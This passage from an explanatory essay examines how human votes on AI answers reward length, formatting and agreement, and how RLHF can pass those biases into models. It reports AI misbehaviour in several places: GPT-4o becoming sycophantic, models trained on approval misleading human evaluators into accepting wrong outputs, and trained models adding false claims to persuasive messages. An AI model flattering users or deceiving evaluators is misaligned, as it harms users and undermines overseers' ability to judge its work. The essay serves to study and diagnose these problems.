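| Covers everything a review should | 71% |
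| Gives constructive feedback | 60% |
| Supports its judgements | 59% |
| Shows understanding of the paper | 57% |

The raters apparently took length as a sign of thoroughness. They worked in the right field and had the paper in front of them, so they were much better equipped than most people who vote on AI text. Padding still influenced them, although their expertise may have made the effect smaller than it would be in a crowd.

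These raters had no shorter version next to the long one, unlike Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters, who rejected padded AI answers. An ordinary vote on two different AI answers probably falls between these two cases, because the voter can see that one answer is longer but has no unpadded copy of it.

The size of the effect is less certain than the range of 70 to 140 implies. That range allows for differences between raters, but they all judged the same ten reviews, and other reviews or ways of padding might give a different result. Writing out the multiple-choice answers might also have made a review clearer, though that is harder to argue for pasting in the abstract of a paper the rater already had.

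Preferring long reviews can be reasonable. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study in which accepted articles with longer reviews later received more citations, which suggests that length may go with quality in ordinary reviews. In the lens model's terms, length may be a valid cue until someone adds words to look thorough. A developer who trains a model on votes could unintentionally encourage such padding, because the training rewards extra words whether or not they add information.

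One remedy is to count the distinct issues a review raises instead of its words. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) describes a measure that groups sentences about the same issue and counts each group once. *WarrantScore* (2026) compares 1,000 reviews with longer versions of them to check whether automatic measures of quality score both versions alike. Voting sites could test their voters similarly by occasionally showing a padded copy of an answer.

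### Authors who rate their own reviews

At the same conference, authors were probably worse judges of the reviews of their own papers than other people were, even though they knew the papers best. Goldberg and colleagues asked authors to rate these reviews, then compared 418 pairs of ratings in which an author had rated one review that recommended acceptance and another that recommended rejection. The two reviews were of similar length, and people who had not written the paper thought they were of similar quality.

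Authors gave the favourable review the higher score in 82% of pairs, counting ties as half, and the average difference was 1.4 points out of 7. An 82% share of votes corresponds to a lead of about 260 leaderboard points, well over twice the effect of tripling a review's length. Ratings by reviewers and outside experts showed no strong trend of this kind.

The authors may sometimes have been right, since they knew their papers best and a review that recommends rejection may contain a misunderstanding that only an author would notice. But it would take a great many such misunderstandings to explain so large a gap in the authors' ratings when everyone else rated the reviews about equally.

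An author who receives a review is like a user who receives an answer, and a favourable review is like an answer that agrees with the user. People chatting with Anthropic's models also tended to vote for answers that matched their beliefs. A rejection can delay an author's career, so the bias is probably weaker among people asking a chatbot about spreadsheets, who have much less at stake. Still, the peer review results are some of the best evidence that onlookers can judge more fairly than the recipient.

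Ratings were noisy in every group. When two people each rated the same two reviews and both had a preference, they disagreed about which was better 28% to 32% of the time, compared with 50% for random ratings. Goldberg and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide the variation in ratings between the quality of the review, the general leniency of the rater and everything else. For outside experts, leniency accounted for 0.44 times as much variation as quality, and everything else accounted for 1.47 times as much. Differences in quality therefore made up about a third of the variation, or 1 / (1 + 0.44 + 1.47).

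Ratings of reviews can still reflect the quality of the reviews. In an older study that Goldberg and colleagues cite, researchers asked for reviews of an invented manuscript with deliberate flaws. Editors rated the reviews somewhat higher when the reviewers had found more of the flaws.

### Length and helpfulness votes on product reviews

Shoppers who click "helpful" under a product review are usually onlookers who are considering the product but generally cannot question the reviewer. In 2010, Mudambi and Schuff analysed 1,587 Amazon reviews of six products and found that longer reviews received a larger share of helpful votes. The link was stronger for products with features that buyers can compare, such as cameras and printers, than for music and games, which buyers judge more by taste.

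This pattern fits the idea that readers reward length when the extra words add useful facts. A longer printer review can cover speed, noise and the cost of ink, while a longer song review may not help someone decide whether they would like the song. But the study is observational, and people who write long reviews may also know more about the product. No one checked whether readers of the long reviews made better purchases, so we can't tell from the votes whether length was a valid cue.

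Helpfulness votes also depend on things outside the text. In 2009, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical Amazon reviews, which people had copied from one product's page to another's. The review whose star rating was closer to its product's average tended to receive better helpfulness votes. Readers seem to have judged a review partly by whether other reviewers agreed with it.

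Shoppers have their own money at stake, so they have a better reason to read carefully than most people who vote on AI answers. They also see star ratings and vote counts before they vote, while Arena voters see neither for the answers they compare.

### Votes that other people can see

Visible votes can influence later ones. This effect, called herding, is hard to measure from ordinary records. Sinan Aral told MIT News that a high-scoring comment may be good, or may have attracted votes because it already had some.

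Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, separated these explanations by planting the first vote themselves. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments on a news site similar to Reddit to receive a fake up-vote, a fake down-vote or no fake vote. Because the assignment was random, the comments in each group should have been equally good on average, so any later difference in the groups' scores must have come from the planted votes.

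According to the abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*, a planted up-vote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average. The 32% is a relative increase, so if 5% of readers would normally up-vote a comment, about 6.6% would do so after a planted up-vote. Planted down-votes had no lasting effect of this size, because other readers tended to correct them with up-votes.

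Herding can raise a comment's score without changing anyone's opinion, because a visible vote can prompt more people to vote. Muchnik and colleagues found that planted votes increased turnout on a site where people already tended to vote up, and they also found evidence of changed opinions. Suppose ten readers vote on a comment, eight up and two down, for a score of +6. If a visible vote draws in ten more readers who split the same way, the score doubles to +12.

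Early votes affect later ones, which Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls path dependence. Two equally good comments can end up with different scores because one happened to get a favorable first vote. The size of the effect varied by topic and by whether readers saw the opinions of friends or enemies, so the 25% figure may not apply to other sites.

A music experiment by Salganik and Watts shows how to check for herding. Some groups of listeners could see what earlier members of their group had downloaded, while others chose independently. Haldar's *The difference between a herd and a crowd* explains that the researchers used a song's success among the independent listeners as their measure of its quality. When listeners could see earlier choices, the best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely became hits, but the songs in between could reach almost any level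 of popularity. Popularity among independent listeners only measures what people like, so the design can detect herding but not a bias that every listener shares.

Votes on AI answers avoid most of this problem as long as each person votes without seeing other votes on the same pair. If a site published transcripts with running totals and let onlookers vote, early voters might choose an answer for its bold headings, and later ones might choose it because it was already ahead. The simplest remedy is to hide the totals from people until they have voted.

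### The settings compared

The effect sizes in the rows below measure different things, so a larger number does not necessarily mean a stronger bias. A share of votes is the estimated or measured chance that the version with the cue gets the higher rating.

| Setting | Cue | Effect size | Outcome check | Kind of rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Fox lecture | Impressive delivery and credentials | Unknown, as there was no comparison lecture | The researchers wrote the content to be meaningless | 11 people who could ask questions and 44 onlookers |
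| Videos of fluent lecturers | Fluent delivery | Higher ratings of the instructor | Memory test, with no significant gain in learning | Students watching a recording |
| Harvard physics classes | Polished lecture instead of group work | +0.56 standard deviations in felt learning, or about 65% of votes | Test scores 0.46 standard deviations lower | Students in the class |
| Courses with many sections | Overall rating of the instructor | Correlation with learning of .23 before correction for small studies | Shared final exam | Students in the class |
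| Silent clips of teachers | Manner and movement | Correlation of .76 with students' ratings | None | Onlookers |
| Lengthened peer reviews | Length | 64% of votes | Researchers added words but no useful content | Expert onlookers who had the paper |
| Authors' ratings of reviews | A favourable verdict | 82% of votes | Ratings by people who were not authors | The people the reviews were about |
| Amazon reviews | Length | Larger share of helpful votes | None | Shoppers, mostly onlookers |
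| Comments on a news site | A planted up-vote | Final scores 25% higher | Random assignment of the planted vote | Readers who could see earlier votes |

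## What totalling the votes removes, and what it passes on to training

Collecting more votes cancels out random mistakes, but not a preference that most voters share. If most voters favour bold type, the ten-thousandth voter is as likely to favour it as the first. Even random mistakes cancel only if people vote independently, which they may not do when they can see running totals.

### A worked example

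Suppose system A gives better answers than system B and would win 55% of votes if everyone judged on merit. If 40% of voters instead choose at random, half of them pick A, so its share falls to 53% (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 55%), and it still wins by a smaller margin.

Next, suppose that everyone votes attentively but B's presentation raises its win odds by 30%. On merit, the odds in A's favour are 55/45, or 1.22 to 1. Dividing by 1.30 gives 0.94 to 1, so A gets about 48% of the votes and B moves ahead. If presentation raises B's odds by only 7%, A keeps about 53%. B moves ahead once the increase exceeds 22%, because A's odds on merit are 22% better than even.

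The table shows roughly how likely A is to be ahead after different numbers of votes.

| Situation | A's expected share | After 100 votes | After 1,000 votes | After 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes on merit | 55% | 84% | 99.9% | Almost certain |
| 40% vote at random | 53% | 73% | 97% | Almost certain |
| B's presentation adds 7% to its odds | 53% | 75% | 98% | Almost certain |
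| B's presentation adds 30% to its odds | 48% | 38% | 16% | 0.1% |

More votes make the right result more likely in the first three rows but less likely in the last row. With only 100 votes, the better system in that row still has a fair chance of leading by luck.

The example's figures come from Compar:IA, where Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold type went with about 30% higher odds of winning after one exchange and 7% higher odds after several. In the example, bold type causes these increases, though it may not in reality, and B's answers have that much more bold type in every vote. When the researchers adjusted for length and language, the increase after one exchange was 15.8%, which would leave A ahead with 51%. The example therefore shows how presentation could reverse a ranking, but it isn't evidence that bold type has reversed a real one.

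A statistical test can show that a difference in votes is unlikely to be due to chance, but not whether voters chose the better answers or just the more attractive ones. When two systems are about equally popular, the 95% margin of error on a share of n votes is roughly 98/√n percentage points, or four points with 600 votes. If two systems are equally good but style alone produces a 54–46 split, the difference will therefore look statistically significant after about 600 votes.

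In the French records, adjusting for formatting changed the scores of 87 of the 116 systems by a statistically significant amount. With 137,113 votes, the researchers could measure the association between formatting and votes quite precisely, but they still couldn't tell whether it was a bias.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how much a ranking depends on individual votes. They estimated each vote's contribution to the gap between two systems, removed the votes that contributed most, and recalculated the ranking. In a public sample of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two changed which system came first.

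The top two systems were both versions of GPT-4. In the two votes, the second-place version had lost to much weaker systems, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets matter a lot in the Bradley-Terry model, where a vote affects a score more when the result is further from the prediction. If a system is predicted to beat an opponent 90% of the time, a loss to that opponent lowers its score about nine times as much as a win raises it.

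| Contest | Who or what decided each result | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | The score of the game | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | An AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Expert annotators | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

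These figures describe the worst case, in which the removed votes are chosen specifically to change the leader. Removing two votes at random would almost never do so. A ranking can be this fragile even if nobody acts dishonestly.

Any ranking is fragile when the leaders are nearly level, so fragility is not evidence of style bias. The ranking of basketball teams was also very sensitive to a few results, even though nobody votes on who wins a basketball game.

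A heavily biased ranking could also pass this test easily. If almost every voter preferred longer answers, the system with the longest answers might lead by so much that removing thousands of votes would still leave it in first place.

Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more stable because experts judged carefully designed questions. That may be right, but MT-bench compared only six systems, and the top two may have been further apart. Separating these explanations would require experts and visitors to judge the same systems on the same questions.

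### Careless, dishonest and arbitrary votes

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested the effect of bad votes on a similar sample of Arena data covering 64 systems. They first replaced some votes with random ones to simulate careless visitors. In a second test, they simulated a dishonest developer who always voted for its own system. The table shows the ranks of three systems when bad votes made up 10% of the data.

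| System | Original rank | With random votes | With votes for that system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |

The random votes moved one system up five places and another down five, as expected from noise. When only 5% of votes were random, Llama-2-13b-chat moved down two places instead of up. The three systems together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes, so each had fairly few results, and changing a few of them could affect its rank.

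Dishonest votes are more like a bias, because they all favour the same system and collecting more votes won't cancel them out if the same share are dishonest. But they come from someone who wants a particular system to win, not from readers who like its style. A developer that wanted to cheat would first have to recognise its own system's answers. Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that identified at least 91% of a model's answers and correctly ruled out 87% to 90% of other answers. In October 2024, they also got automated votes past Arena's bot checks, voting only for ties to avoid distorting the rankings.

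Careless votes are hard to find afterwards because careful people disagree too. In one study, four computer science students compared answers to broad questions, such as how to improve the education system, with unlimited time and the option to ask for clarification. Their agreement on qualities such as reasoning and writing style still ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

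Removing people who often disagree with the majority is a risky way for a site to clean its data. If most voters prefer a well-formatted wrong answer, the people who notice the error will be in the minority, and removing them would make the remaining votes more consistent and more biased. Checking voters with questions that have known answers would be safer, at least for votes meant to measure accuracy.

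### How a reward model learns from votes

A reward model calculates a score, r, for each answer from the text of the prompt and the answer. It predicts the vote between two answers from the difference r₁ − r₂, using the same formula that leaderboards use for systems. Training fits the scores to the recorded votes, but because the model calculates them from text, it can also score answers that nobody has voted on.

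This procedure doesn't separate good reasons for a vote from bad ones. Suppose two answers have the same content, but one uses bold type, which raises its odds of winning by 30%. The scores that best fit the votes will differ by ln 1.30, or about 0.26, in favour of the answer with bold type. More votes will make the estimate of this difference more precise, but they won't bring it closer to zero.

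The developer then trains a language model to write answers that score highly, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A setting called β limits how far the model can move from its original behaviour. In an idealised version of this training, the odds that the model chooses one answer over another change as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

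Suppose the model used bold type in half of its answers before training. After training with β at 1, it will use bold type in 57% of them, which matches the voters' preference. The share rises to 79% with β at 0.2 and 93% with β at 0.1. A modest preference among voters can therefore lead the model to use bold type in almost every answer.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, in the idealised case of unlimited votes and perfect optimisation. No developer has either, so the analysis cannot predict how large the effect will be in a real system. The paper attributes sycophancy to the voters' preferences, not to a failure of the reward model. If so, a reward model that predicted votes perfectly would still pass the bias on.

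Training does not necessarily amplify a bias in the votes, though. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether a model becomes more or less agreeable depends on how agreement correlates with reward among the answers it already gives. If its agreeable answers tend to be worse in other ways, and the votes reflect this, training could make it less agreeable. The same reasoning should apply to length or formatting.

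### When reward models go further than people

A reward model can also get voters' preferences wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave four reward models the same pairs of altered answers they showed to people. The models chose the version with added jargon 47.5% of the time, while a majority of the human raters did so 20.9% of the time. The models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, well above the rate for the researchers, who judged those pairs themselves. For both features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs.

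The models were close to indifferent between technical and plain wording, while people disliked jargon. The jargon result therefore doesn't mean that the models had a strong preference for it.

Their training data may explain this, because its annotators slightly favoured answers with jargon, which may often have come with real expertise. (When only one answer used a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time.) A reward model that learns to associate jargon with good answers will still score an answer higher when someone adds jargon that doesn't improve it. In lens-model terms, jargon may have been a valid cue in the training data but not in the experiment.

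Part of the gap may therefore come from the experiment, in which people could compare the jargon with a plain version. The reward models may have learned the annotators' preferences quite well but failed to match those of different people in a different situation.

The researchers also tried to correct the models, including for three features at once. For each feature, they took pairs in which neither answer had it, added it to the losing answer, and trained the models on the new pairs. This can teach a model, for example, that adding jargon doesn't make a bad answer good.

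| Feature | Chosen before correction | Chosen after correction | Chosen by human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | About 23% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | 38.5% | Lower than the models before correction |

Scores on a general test of reward models fell by only about 0.9%. Correcting for list formatting or flattery alone slightly increased disagreement with people, though those increases could be due to chance. The method takes few resources and looks useful, but it only works on cues that the developer has identified and decided to discourage. It isn't obvious that developers should discourage lists, since people in the study strongly preferred them.

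### More convincing without being more correct

Training a model on human approval can also make people worse at judging its outputs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared language models before and after RLHF on question answering and programming. Human evaluators approved more outputs after the training, but the outputs were not necessarily more correct. The evaluators made more mistakes, especially by accepting wrong outputs, which they did substantially more often.

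In the question-answering task, they also marked more incorrect arguments as correct with 100% confidence. In the programming task, the increase was mainly in incorrect programs they accepted with 75% confidence.

This experiment suggests that voters who catch most errors when a developer tests them on one model's answers may not keep doing so once the developer trains on approval, because the errors that remain are the ones people tend to miss. Collecting more votes from the same people would not fix this.

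When models trained on a reward without the same flaws were wrong, they misled the evaluators much less often. This is evidence that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused models to mislead evaluators.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

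The thumb votes were probably only part of the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the votes.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. The company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumb votes, preferences and usage with those for the old version, and the users seemed to like it. Automated tests also looked good, though none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, a decision it later described as wrong.

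The user trial was a poor check because it relied on much the same kind of approval that training had rewarded. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on those votes will flatter them and then do well in a test based on thumbs-up votes. A larger trial would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the model. Onlookers might have been a better check because the praise was not aimed at them.

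### Training on simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over audiences that read messages but could not question the writers. The set-up resembles voting by onlookers, except that GPT-4o mini simulated the audiences by playing 20 people with different backgrounds. Each simulated person read two messages, commented on them and chose one.

The researchers had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. In one training method, each model learned from the messages that most of the audience preferred. In another, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems such as false claims. The table shows the results of the second method.

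| Task and model | Share of simulated votes against the untrained version | Messages with false claims before training | Messages with false claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

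False claims became more common in five of the six rows, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, the model changed "at least 78" deaths to 80.

The paper's abstract reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. This is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts in the fifth row, but more than 95% of posts still contained none. Training Llama on the same task reduced disinformation. The main comparison is with untrained models, so some of the changes could come from any additional training, regardless of what the audience liked.

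El and Zou tested one of the trained models on real people. Participants compared sales pitches from the trained and untrained versions of Llama and said which would make them more likely to buy the product. They chose the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which is equivalent to a lead of about 43 leaderboard points. The result suggests that a model can learn something about what persuades people from training on simulated audiences.

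But false claims can't explain much of that lead. The share of pitches containing them rose by only about a third of a percentage point, or one pitch in 300, while the trained version's share of the vote was six points above half. Most of the lead must have come from something else, perhaps livelier wording or a better choice of product features. The false claims look more like a side effect of training for approval than the reason people preferred the new pitches.

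### Predicting votes instead of collecting them

In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates a new system's score before enough people have voted on it. It uses a reward model that Arena trained on millions of votes. AutoEval takes real prompts and answers from the site, has the new system answer the same prompts, and calculates the probability that a voter would prefer each answer. It then combines these predicted votes with human votes on other systems to produce a score. This takes less than an hour, and Arena labels the score as an AutoEval result until enough human votes arrive.

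Arena tested the method by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and using it to score systems released later. The predicted ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. AutoEval picked the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time when two systems were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. Arena also says that its text model predicts people's preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading language models used as judges.

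These results are impressive for predicting votes, but they provide no direct evidence about whether the preferred answers were correct. If visitors favour confident wording or bold type regardless of content, a reward model that predicts their votes well must also give higher scores to answers with these features. AutoEval can reduce the random error in a new system's score because it avoids the errors people make when they are careless or bored, but any preference that voters share will remain. AutoEval uses Arena's usual ranking method, so style control can presumably correct its scores as much as it corrects scores from human votes.

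The 0.98 may also fall once developers use AutoEval to choose which models to release. Arena suggests using it to shortlist models before a full test with voters. A developer who scores 50 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to pick one that the reward model overrates, even without training on its scores. Arena's test covered systems from before the public launch, when developers presumably had less chance to select models this way.

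Arena has also launched a separate leaderboard that accounts for both factual accuracy and human preference. Checking facts adds information that cannot come from collecting more votes or predicting votes better.
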